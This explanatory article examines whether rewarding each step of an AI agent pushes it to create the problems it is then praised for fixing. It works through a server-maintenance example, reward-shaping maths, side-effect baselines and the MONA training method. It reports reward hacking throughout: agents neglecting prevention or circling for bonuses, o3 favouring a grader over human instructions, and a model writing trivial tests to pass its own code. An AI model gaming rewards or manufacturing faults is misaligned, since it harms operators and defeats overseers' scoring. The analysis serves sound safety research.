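# Whether rewarding reasonable-looking actions pushes agents to create the problems they solve

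## What it means to reward each step an agent takes

Step approval is a way of training an artificial intelligence (AI) agent in which a supervisor scores each action by how reasonable or useful it looks. The usual alternative, outcome reward, scores only the final result. Researchers proposed step approval partly for safety, because an agent whose every step must look sensible to a supervisor is less likely to get good-looking results by means nobody understands. But people tend to notice a repair and rarely notice that nothing went wrong, so an agent may get more approval for fixing faults than for preventing them, and would then benefit when faults occur.

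Suppose a company puts a software agent in charge of its web servers, and an engineer reads the agent's log each day and scores each step it took. One night a disk fills up and the company's website goes down. The agent finds the cause within minutes, deletes old files, restarts the database and writes a clear account of the incident. The engineer gives each step a high score. The agent could have prevented the outage by deleting the old files a week earlier, but that would have added only one routine line to the log and earned a middling score. The engineer was right that each step was a good response to a full disk, but she didn't see that the agent could have kept the disk from filling up.

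### Reward, return and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A state is the situation the agent faces at a given moment (for example, the disk is 92% full and the site is up), and an action is what it does next. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In step approval, the reward comes from the supervisor or from a process reward model, a second AI model that developers train to score steps in the supervisor's place. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training changes this policy.

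Ordinary reinforcement learning does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a score of 8 that arrives two steps later adds 8 × 0.81 = 6.48 to the value of acting now. With γ = 0.5 it adds 2, and with γ = 0 it adds nothing. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so a small increase in γ near 1 gives distant rewards much more weight.

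When training adds rewards up, an action gets credit for everything that follows it, including praise for fixing a problem the action itself caused. Setting γ to 0 removes that credit. This is called myopic training, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on it. "Rewarding each step" therefore specifies what the supervisor looks at, but not whether training adds the scores together. Two agents with the same supervisor and the same scores can have quite different incentives depending on that choice.

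### Where step approval came from

For the server agent, an outcome reward might be the number of minutes the website was up this quarter. This rewards prevention even if nobody notices it. But the reward comes late and doesn't show which of several thousand actions helped, and the agent can increase it by bad means, such as tampering with the program that measures uptime.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), described a different kind of agent in his December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on Arbital. He imagined an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. At each choice, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate every available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano favored this design largely because of what happens when designers make mistakes. An agent with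 a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the fact. If Hugh rates actions apathetically, Arthur will act half-heartedly, and Hugh will probably notice. The drawback is that Hugh's judgment limits Arthur's choices. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the good moves.

Two details of the proposal matter for whether an agent creates problems. Arthur compares the ratings of his available actions without adding up the ratings he might earn later. Hugh is supposed to give higher ratings to actions he expects to turn out better. An overseer who managed this would give early disk cleaning an excellent score. The engineer in the example falls short of this because she has a day's log to get through and nothing in it prompts her to think about last week.

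Researchers first tested this idea on language models with math problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on school word problems. Models that learned from final answers alone got about as many answers wrong (23.5%) as models that learned to imitate worked solutions (22.3%). But among correct answers, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions contained a faulty step, against 11.4% for the model that imitated worked solutions. These last two figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. In one solution, about a man who uses six face masks a day, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled six, and got the right total for two days.

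The same team also trained a process reward model to predict whether the steps so far in a solution were correct, using 1,560 machine-written solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. During reinforcement learning, the solver generated 96 candidates for each step and kept the one the reward model scored highest, treating every step as a separate episode.

Uesato and colleagues also made a safety argument, which they listed among the motivations that nobody had yet tested. An assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users score each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences does not raise the score of the nudge that caused it, so training does not reinforce the nudge for causing it. They noted that the distinction applies to any sequence of actions, not only to steps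 of reasoning. However, their argument holds only if each action gets credit for its own score alone. If the training procedure adds scores up, the nudge also gets credit for the easy praise that comes later, just as letting the disk fill gets credit for the praise for handling the outage.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied step-level supervision to harder mathematics and at a much larger scale. The OpenAI team used about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labelers marked a correct and reasonable step positive if it moved the solution forward and neutral if it didn't. They marked all other steps negative. The team's process reward model chose among many candidate solutions to each problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared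 with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), described the work as rewarding each correct step of reasoning. This is a little misleading, because the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the step scores; the reward model only selected among its attempts. The result is good evidence that step labels produce a better reward model, but it has little bearing on how an agent behaves once its own rewards depend on that reward model.

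The paper's appendix includes a suggestive anecdote from early in the project, when labellers built solutions one step at a time, continuing from a positive step or, if there was none, from a neutral one. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps "that said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". The model wasn't being trained to pad its work, so this is not a case of problem creation, but it does show that a series of individually reasonable steps can make little progress.

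### Four forms of problem creation

Problem creation is any behaviour that gives an agent more problems it can be rewarded for solving. It need not involve sabotage, and most everyday cases are fairly mundane.

| Form | Everyday example | What the server agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting prevention | A caretaker leaves the gutters blocked, then earns thanks for mopping up the flood | Let the disk fill |
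| Reporting a false problem | A mechanic tells a driver that sound brake pads have worn out | Raise an alarm about a healthy server and "restore" it |
| Adding needless or easy work | A clerk splits one request into five forms and processes each | Restart services that were running well and log each restart as a fix |
| Causing real harm | The owner of a tyre shop scatters nails on the road outside | Install a faulty setting and remove it once the site goes down |

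A supervisor would have to check something different in each case. To expose a false alarm, the engineer has to look at the server as well as the agent's account of it. Needless work leaves an accurate record, so the supervisor has to judge whether anyone needed it. Deliberate damage involves an action in the log that an attentive reader could recognise and mark down. Neglect is harder to penalise, because step approval scores only the actions an agent takes. An agent with limited time also cannot prevent every problem, so calling an omission neglect requires a baseline for how much a decent agent would have prevented.

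### Incentive, learned behaviour and intention

An agent that would profit from outages is not necessarily causing them on purpose. There are three separate questions here, and they need different evidence.

An agent has an incentive to create problems if some course of action that includes creating them brings a higher return than the best course that does not. Whether this is true depends on the reward rule and the environment, and in simple cases one can work it out on paper before training anything.

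Whether training produces the behaviour depends on what the agent tries. A learning procedure can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, and if breaking the site by installing a faulty setting takes four unusual actions in a row, the agent may never try it. Neglect should be much easier to learn, since an untrained agent neglects things by default. DeepMind (2020) describes a well-known case from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The extra reward created an incentive to go round in circles hitting the same blocks, because that was now the best policy, and the boat learned to do it. This is reward hacking, getting a high score through behaviour the designer did not want, and it resembles the clerk with five forms more than the tyre shop.

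An agent can also perform a hack that reinforcement learning gave it no incentive to perform. Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes this incentive for certain multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the agent never performs them. A model might have learned them elsewhere.

Intention is the hardest of the three to define. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes ascribing intent to AI systems as contentious and notes that no theory of intent is generally accepted. It defines intention in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing what it does. Roughly, this means asking whether the server agent left the disk alone partly because of the later praise, and whether it would have cleaned the disk if outages earned it nothing. There seems little point in asking this about the boat.

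With recent language models, there is more point in asking whether an agent chooses an action because of the score. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, contrasts simple algorithms, which found high-scoring tricks largely by accident, with current models that discuss fooling the grader in their written reasoning. He cites a benchmark from May 2026 in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale. These rationales are only partial evidence of the model's reasons because, as Uesato and colleagues cautioned, the text a model writes need not match the computation that produces its answer. Rogero also describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that fine-tuned OpenAI's model o3 to hold particular assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading algorithm rewards. When human instructions and the grader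 conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on. This nearly shows that the score was a reason for the model's choices, but the study examined conflicts over grading, not whether models create problems.

The agent's intention may not matter much to the person whose website is down, but it matters more for predicting the agent's behavior. A habit learned in training under one set of conditions may disappear when those conditions change, while an agent that acts to get approval will probably look for new ways to get it.

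### Why human cases are relevant

Doctors, mechanics and firefighters worked under this sort of arrangement long before AI agents did. They know more about the problem than the people who pay or praise them, who see the repair but seldom what caused the problem. One result is what economists call supplier-induced demand, the extra use of a service that a better-informed supplier brings about for its own benefit. There are also decades of records of what people in such cases did when the payment rule changed, which research on AI agents mostly lacks.

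The comparison between people and AI agents is limited. A surgeon has a conscience, a licence to lose and colleagues who might talk about what they do, and any of these may hold back behaviour that the fee schedule rewards. An AI agent may have no equivalent restraint, or may have a fairly strong one from other parts of its training. A training run can also try out and reinforce more behaviour in a day than a repair shop gets through in years, and a company may then run thousands of copies of the resulting agent. However, agents are easier to check, because an engineer can replay an agent's log or put the agent through a staged outage, which patients cannot easily do with their doctors. Human evidence can show that people respond to a reward for solving problems they could also produce, and which safeguards changed their behaviour, but not how often a trained agent would respond the same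 way.

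## When adding up approval makes a problem worth creating

A simplified version of the server agent's job has two states. In the calm state, the website is up, and the agent can either do maintenance, which earns a score of m = 1, or neglect the disk, which earns b = 0. Neglect leads to the broken state, in which the site is down. Repairing the site earns R = 5 and restores the calm state. In this version, the engineer correctly gives maintenance a higher score than neglect.

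An agent that neglects the disk and then repairs the site collects b + γR over the two steps. An agent that does maintenance twice collects m + γm. Creating the problem therefore pays whenever

γ(R − m) > m − b

The right-hand side is the score the agent gives up now by skipping maintenance. The left-hand side is the discounted extra score it gets one step later by doing a repair instead of more maintenance. With the numbers above, the condition becomes 4γ > 1, so neglect followed by repair scores higher at any discount factor above 0.25. At γ = 0.9, the two-step totals are 4.5 for neglect and repair and 1.9 for maintenance. The repair puts the agent back in the calm state, so it can repeat the cycle. Over an endless run, the returns are about 23.7 for neglect and repair and 10 for maintenance. In myopic training, where γ = 0, the agent does maintenance.

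The incentive remains even when a repair earns much less than five points. At γ = 0.9, any R above 2.11 is enough. As γ approaches 1, the threshold falls to 2, so a repair only has to earn more than two rounds of maintenance do.

On a real server, an agent that skips disk maintenance usually does something else with the time, such as answering a support ticket, and the engineer may give that a 1 too. Then b equals m, and any premium for repair makes neglect worthwhile. But a neglected disk doesn't always fill up. If neglect causes an outage with probability p, the condition becomes γp(R − m) > m − b, and in the example p has to exceed 0.28. Neglect is also less rewarding when faults develop slowly. If it takes three neglected steps to bring the site down, neglect still earns slightly more than maintenance, 3.65 to 3.44. If it takes four, maintenance earns more, 4.10 to 3.28. Both comparisons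 assume the agent earns nothing while it waits.

### How large a penalty would have to be

An obvious remedy is to give the neglectful step a lower score. If a repair still earns 5, neglect must score below 1.9 − 4.5 = −2.6 for maintenance to earn the higher total.

This is an odd score to ask a supervisor to give, because leaving a disk alone for a day doesn't look 3.6 points worse than cleaning it. The figure also depends on how she will later score a repair. If she decides that a good repair deserves 10, the required score for neglect drops to −7.1, although the neglect is no worse than before.

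She also has to notice the neglect. If she catches it one time in ten, the agent loses only a tenth of the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed 26. But with a penalty that large, honest agents lose a lot when she makes a mistake. If she wrongly takes ordinary maintenance for neglect one time in fifty, an honest agent loses 0.52 per step on average, more than half of what maintenance earns. This narrows the gap the penalty was supposed to create.

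### The same loop in early robots and games

Researchers knew about this structure long before anyone trained language models. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives a well-known hypothetical example of a vacuum robot. If the robot's score is the amount of dirt it collects, its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and collect it again. Dumping earns b = 0, and collecting is the repair.

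Other cases came from actual attempts to speed up learning. An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task may never reach it by trial and error, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. In the lecture notes *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a soccer robot whose designers added a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. Losing contact carries no penalty and creates another chance to earn the reward.

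The bicycle is the best documented of the early examples. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance and to reach a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The rider went round in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, near its starting point. (Parr's version of the story has a bonus for balancing, with circles as the low-risk way to keep collecting it. Randløv and Alstrøm's own explanation was the missing punishment for driving away.)

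Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the bicycle example to a row of positions with a goal at the right end. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. A bonus of 3 for each step to the right raises that step's reward to 2, so a step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, a rider can earn more than the goal's 100 points by moving back and forth for long enough.

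The boat that circled to hit the same green blocks is a slightly different case, because the game kept supplying targets and the boat didn't have to create them. It is still relevant because each hit earned the same reward whether or not the boat had moved further along the track.

The loops in these cases were short enough to find by accident, so the cases don't show how easily training would produce a longer one, such as neglecting a system for weeks until it fails and then fixing the outage.

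*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the general problem. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. In the server example, approval and uptime are hackable because approval ranks the loop above maintenance and uptime ranks it below. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may choose actions at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Getting approval roughly right therefore can't rule out the problem in general, though it can when the agent has only a few policies to choose from. In the two-state example, keeping R below 2.11 would be enough.

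### Charging for the breakage

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which represents how good it is to be there. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 0 in the calm state and −4 in the broken one, the step that breaks the site has F = 0.9 × (−4) − 0 = −3.6, and the step that repairs it has F = 0 − (−4) = 4. The repair comes one step later, so its F is discounted to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the total over the loop is zero.

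The same cancellation happens on any path. Each state the agent passes through adds its potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, and γ makes the two amounts match after discounting. After T steps the only terms left are γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the second is the same for every policy that starts in the same place, so the shaping can't change how policies rank. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of this theory, points out that people sometimes overstate the result. The cancellation only prevents an agent from raising its total by going round a loop, and single steps around the loop can still earn positive shaping rewards.

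However, adding F to the engineer's existing scores would not help. Potential-based shaping preserves whichever policy was best to begin with, which here is the loop, so the loop would still earn 4.5 and maintenance 1.9. Shaping helps only if the praise for the repair is itself the shaping term. The engineer could split her 5 into 1 for a competent step's work and 4 for getting the site back up, and award the 4 as a difference in potential. A repair would still earn 5, but neglect would now earn −3.6, so the loop would earn 0.9 and maintenance 1.9.

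Bahrpeyma makes a related distinction between adding to a task reward and replacing it, and the guarantees apply directly only to additions. Step approval often replaces the task reward entirely, which leaves no original objective for the shaping to preserve. Someone then has to decide which part of the approval is the objective and which part is guidance, and the result in the example depends mostly on that decision.

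To score this way, the engineer has to know the discount factor and how much worse an outage is than calm, measured on the same scale as her praise. She also has to notice that the site went down, but she doesn't have to find out why. A disk that fails by itself also lowers the agent's score by 3.6, but the agent gets the deduction back when it repairs the site, and the deductions cancel for every policy alike. Not having to find the cause is a large practical advantage over a penalty of 26 for neglect she can prove, because outages are much easier to see than their causes.

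The penalty for letting the system break has to match the reward for repairing it. Suppose she sets the potential of the broken state at only −2 but still gives 5 for a repair. Neglect then scores −1.8, but the loop as a whole scores 2.7, so the agent is again rewarded for creating the outage.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) later described the full set of changes that preserve the best policies when the environment is known.

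### Scoring against the best available step

A different approach leaves the states alone and changes what the engineer compares each action with. Write M(s, a) for her approval of action a in state s. Instead of paying M, pay the shortfall from the highest approval the agent could have earned in the same state:

M(s, a) − max M(s, ·)

In the calm state the best available score is 1, so neglect earns −1 and maintenance earns 0. In the broken state the best available score is 5, so a perfect repair also earns 0. The loop totals −1 and maintenance totals 0, whatever the discount factor. The agent no longer gains by causing an outage, because the most it can earn in any state is 0.

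This state-relative approval closely resembles the advantage of an action in reinforcement learning. In their work on reward learning, Skalse and colleagues define the advantage as the return the agent expects if it takes that action now, minus the return it expects from following its policy. For the best possible policy, no action has a positive advantage. Klassen notes that a potential equal to the best achievable return has a similar effect because it makes the best return from every state zero, which would also make learning easy. However, a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task.

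State-relative approval needs no discount factor and no common scale for calm days and outages, but it does require the engineer to score actions the agent didn't take. On a calm day she has to realise that the agent could have cleaned the disk. During an outage she has to know how good a repair could be, which is harder. Suppose she expects the best possible repair to be worth 3, but the agent's repair impresses her and she gives it 5. The repair now earns +2 and the loop earns −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent again has an incentive to create outages. This incentive returns whenever her score for the repair exceeds her estimate of the best possible one by more than 1.11 points, as it may if she keeps underestimating what the agent can do in an emergency.

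Comparing with the best action rather than a typical one also matters. Suppose the agent's only other option in the broken state is to leave the site down, for a score of 0. The average available score is then 0.5 in the calm state and 2.5 in the broken state. If the engineer rewards the agent with approval minus this average, neglect earns −0.5, repair earns 2.5 and maintenance earns 0.5. The loop of neglect and repair comes to 1.75, compared with 0.95 for two rounds of maintenance. The agent scores higher by letting the site break because the gap between a good and a bad response is wider in an emergency than on a quiet day.

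### Deducting the praise that comes next

The engineer could also subtract, from each score, the best approval that the next state makes available:

M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, ·)

Neglect leads to a state where the agent can earn 5, so neglect scores 0 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.5. Repair leads back to calm, where the agent can earn at most 1, so repair scores 5 − 0.9 = 4.1. Maintenance scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Neglect followed by repair totals −4.5 + 0.9 × 4.1 = −0.81, and two rounds of maintenance total 0.19.

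This conversion takes the approval for an action and subtracts the discounted value of the highest approval available in the next state, giving a reward of M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, ·). The formula is a rearranged Bellman equation, which defines the long-run value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. With this reward, the long-run value of each action is exactly M(s, a). Training still adds up rewards over time, but an agent that maximises the total will choose the action with the highest approval in its current state.

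The conversion is also more closely related to the other two methods than it looks, because it equals state-relative approval plus a potential-based term with Φ(s) = −max M(s, ·). Φ is −1 for the calm state and −5 for the broken one, the same difference of 4 as before.

| Scoring rule (γ = 0.9) | Maintenance | Neglect | Repair | Maintenance twice | Neglect, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
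| Plain approval | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Repair premium paid as a change in potential | 1 | −3.6 | 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Approval minus the best available | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Approval minus the discounted best in the next state | 0.1 | −4.5 | 4.1 | 0.19 | −0.81 |

To use the conversion, the engineer has to know which state each action led to and how much praise she would give there, so she can't finalise the score for neglect until she knows whether the site went down. She may also find it strange to give −4.5 to a step she thought was a bit lazy. But unlike state-relative approval, the conversion doesn't require her to imagine better alternatives to that step.

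In each of the three corrected rows, maintenance beats the loop by exactly 1, which is m − b, the engineer's preference for maintenance on a calm day. If she had given both actions the same score, the margin would be zero under every rule, and the agent would have no reason to clean the disk. Rescoring can remove the gain from an outage, but the preference for prevention has to come from the engineer's scores.

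### When only improvements count

If the engineer uses the version with potentials but records only improvements, the repair still earns 5, the 3.6 penalty for breaking the site disappears, and the score for neglect returns to 0. These are the scores she started with, so plain approval, at least in this example, is potential-based shaping without the losses.

A supervisor can easily, without intending to, reward the repair but not penalize the slow filling of the disk, because only the repair appears in the log. Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward for the bicycle had a similar gap: it rewarded riding toward the goal but didn't penalize riding away from it.

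Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) calculated the size of such a bonus in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. If the designer rewards every rise in potential and ignores every fall, an agent that completes a closed loop earns half the sum of the sizes of all the changes in potential along it. In the server loop, potential falls by 4 and rises by 4, so the agent earns 4 per trip before discounting. Under proper potential-based shaping, it earns almost nothing for the same trip.

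They then trained agents on two small grid mazes, one of which required the agent to find a single gap in a line of lava. Some agents received potential-based shaping from the straight-line distance to the goal. Others received a bonus based on the same distance, but only when it shrank. None of the 20 runs with the improvement-only bonus learned either task, and agents given this bonus went in loops in nearly every test episode. With potential-based shaping, final success averaged 97% in the easier maze and 61% in the one with lava, compared with 100% and 76% with no shaping. The comparison between the two bonuses is very clean because both used the same distance measure, but it comes from only two 9 × 9 grids and one learning algorithm.

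The other rescorings fail differently if the engineer replaces negative scores with zero. Under the next-state deduction, neglect earns 0 instead of −4.5, and the loop earns 3.69 compared with 0.19 for maintenance. Under state-relative approval, every score becomes zero, so the agent gains nothing by causing outages but also has no signal to learn from.

Language models now write reward functions too, and they sometimes repeat the old mistake in a simpler form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) mostly used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write shaping rewards for agents in grid worlds. One task required the agent to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the generated functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. On another task with a key and a locked door, agents succeeded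 11.5% of the time when the model revised its reward function using only the results of a trial run, and 70.7% when the prompt also listed common mistakes. The team's automatic check for high reward with few successes was less reliable, and seems to have raised false alarms on some tasks.

Rewarding an achievement only once is a common compromise. As Wang and colleagues note, a one-time bonus stops an agent from collecting more reward by repeating the achievement, but it can still change which course of action the agent prefers. If the engineer gives 5 for the first repair of the quarter and 1 for any later one, the agent still gains by causing one outage. Such a rule limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to cause it, and the same is true of some caps on carbon credits.

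### Changing standards and other limits of the theory

The engineer's view of outages may change over time. Bahrpeyma reviews a theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko (2012) that allows potentials to change during training, as long as a state's potential is the same when the agent leaves as when it arrived. Suppose the engineer penalizes an outage as if the broken state were worth −4. A few hours later, with customers complaining, she feels it was more like −8 and rewards the repair accordingly. The shaping terms now add up to −3.6 + 0.9 × 8 = 3.6, so the agent gains from the loop. People probably value a rescue most highly while they still need one, so a supervisor who wants to use potentials should set the reward for the repair when the fault appears.

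Bahrpeyma also covers several ways to give bonuses that are not differences in potential. Grant Forbes and colleagues proposed one of these, Generalized Reward Matching, in 2024. The designer can give almost any bonus but must take all of it back before the episode ends, adjusted for discounting. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 4 for a repair requires a deduction of 4.94 two steps later. A newer method from the same group corrects each bonus using the agent's estimates of future reward, and works without a fixed end point. Its guarantee depends on training settling on stable policies.

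These results identify which policy is best, but they don't guarantee that training finds it or that the agent behaves well on the way there. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's maze with lava, the task could end at the goal or with death in the lava, and both endings needed a potential of zero for the cancellation to work. Every other position had a negative potential, so stepping into lava raised the potential to zero in a single step. Halfway along the path, that step earned about +0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Over a whole episode the two routes receive the same total shaping, so lava is never the better choice. But early in training, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 22.5% without shaping.

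The server example has a similar oddity. While the site stays down, each step has a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4, which looks like an incentive to leave it broken. But these rewards only offset the 3.6 penalty the agent has already received. Even if the site never came back up, their discounted total would be 3.6. A procedure that adds rewards without discounting would overstate them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this effect when three of ten runs with a different potential, based on the shortest open path, got stuck in loops in the easier maze. They reversed the sign of the per-step reward, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unresolved.

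Bahrpeyma notes that the theory also covers little of what happens when the potential keeps changing while a neural network learns from it, as happens in most modern training.

### Baselines that reward undoing good work

Designers can also penalise harm directly, by lowering the agent's reward the more it changes the world beyond what its task requires. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind studied such side-effect penalties from 2018 onwards. These penalties measure change against a baseline, and some baselines reward the agent for creating problems.

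The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It penalises every later change, including changes that other people make or that would have happened anyway, so the agent has a reason to interfere with them. An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would look if the agent had done nothing from the start, but it can create another problem. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty, which they called offsetting.

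The server agent could do the same. Suppose the disk is about to fill up, rescuing the site earns a reward of 5, and the agent loses 2 on each step where the world differs from how it would be had the agent done nothing. If the agent rescues the site and keeps it running, it loses 2 on every step from then on, and at γ = 0.9 its return is 5 − 20 = −15. If it rescues the site and lets it go down on the next step, it loses 2 only once and its return is 3. Doing nothing would earn 0, so the best policy is to rescue the site and then undo the rescue.

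A stepwise inaction baseline solves this particular problem by comparing the result of each action with the result of doing nothing on that step only, starting from the current state. The rescue still incurs a penalty of 2, but once the site is healthy, keeping it that way incurs none and breaking it would add another 2. The agent earns 3 if it leaves the site healthy and 1.2 if it undoes the rescue.

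The drawback is that some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens the front door on its way out should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. The agent has a reason to close it under the original inaction baseline, because the door would have stayed shut and the vase intact if the agent had done nothing. Under a stepwise baseline that compares only immediate results, the open door soon becomes part of the current state, and the agent has no reason to go back and close it.

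Neither version of the inaction baseline penalises neglect. If the agent does nothing, the disk fills up and the site goes down, so letting this happen doesn't count as a side effect. The agent can then earn 5 for the repair. Penalising neglect would again require a baseline for how much a decent agent would have prevented.

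## Training each step only on its own approval

The corrections above change the scores, but training still adds them up across steps. Farquhar and colleagues instead use myopic training, which trains each step only on its own score. In their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the supervisor is supposed to consider the future when she sets each score.

### Replacing future reward with a forecast

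In each state s, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the state the action leads to, and V(s′) is the return the agent expects from that state on. In the server example, all of the gain from neglect comes from the second term.

Myopic training drops that term. On its own, this would remove a lot of useful work along with the loop, because many steps are worth taking only for what they make possible later. Deleting old log files does nothing for a website that is already up. MONA therefore adds a different second term:

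r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A(s, a) is the approval, a supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It plays much the same role as Hugh's ratings in Christiano's proposal. The engineer might give disk cleaning r = 0 for its immediate effect and A = 1 for the outage it may prevent. On a calm day the agent then compares 1 for maintenance with 0 for neglect. The score for a repair doesn't affect that choice, so even a score of 500 wouldn't make neglect worthwhile.

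The training procedure hardly changes. The agent still works through whole episodes, from normal operation through outage to repair. Afterwards the training program splits the record into single steps, adds the supervisor's approval of each step to that step's reward, and updates the model as if every step had been a complete task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans if the supervisor recognises each step as useful when it happens.

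When the engineer rates an action, she has to forecast what will happen to the website and ignore how well the agent will score. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA produces an optimal agent if the approval equals the return the best possible policy would collect from the next state onwards. Under the engineer's original scores, however, that policy is the loop. If she correctly forecast the agent's future scores, she would rate neglect at 0 + 0.9 × 26.3 = 23.7 and maintenance at 1 + 0.9 × 23.7 = 22.3, and MONA would teach the agent to let the site go down.

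A second proof requires less of the supervisor. If the approval equals the return that a human expert would get from the next state onwards, the agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert, so MONA can do better than imitation. The approval could come from a hand-written rule, a model of human ratings or a long forecasting exercise. The main condition is that the approval must not depend on observing what the action led to, because hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues relaxed this condition.

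### What the theorem rules out

The paper's main theorem is about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something, such as a state or a score, if it could earn more by setting that thing directly. When a MONA agent picks an action, it has control incentives over the current state, reward and approval, but nothing later. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning also has them over every later state and reward.

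The proof uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over an outage only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through the outage, to a score that training counts towards that action. In the server example, ordinary training creates such a path from neglect, through the outage, to the repair score. MONA removes it by counting the repair score only towards the repair.

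By the same reasoning, the agent's only incentive to prevent an outage is the credit the engineer gives for prevention in today's score. With an outcome reward such as uptime, the agent can find by trial and error that some odd-looking chore keeps the site running, and training can reinforce it. With MONA, the chore earns credit only if the engineer already expects it to help. MONA removes the reward for causing problems, but how much prevention the agent does depends on the engineer's foresight.

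A MONA agent also has an incentive to control the approval for its current step, because it still gains if it can make a bad step look good to the engineer when she scores it.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In one of the paper's experiments, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash set itself a problem and then earned a reward for solving it. The model was already good at simple programming, so the researchers called it a "bad programmer" in the prompt and asked for incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it.

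Each episode has two steps. The model first reads a programming problem in plain language and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A second, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the tests from 0 to 1. It checks that they are valid and correct, but not that they cover the whole problem. The model then writes the program and earns up to 1 for passing its own tests, less a small penalty for long code. The score for the tests counts one-tenth as much as the score for the program. For each problem, the researchers also kept 10 to 20 good tests out of training to measure how well the programs really worked.

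As Farquhar and colleagues stressed online, the feedback was identical under both training methods. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the program flowed back to the step in which the model wrote the tests. Suppose the model could write either ten varied tests or ten trivial ones, all correct. Its program would pass 60% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the test-writing step earns 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for the varied tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the trivial ones, so training reinforces the trivial tests. Under MONA, the step earns 0.1 either way, so training favors neither.

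The team trained ten models with each method, using different random seeds. The ordinary models earned more training reward than the models trained with MONA, but their programs did worse on the held-out tests.

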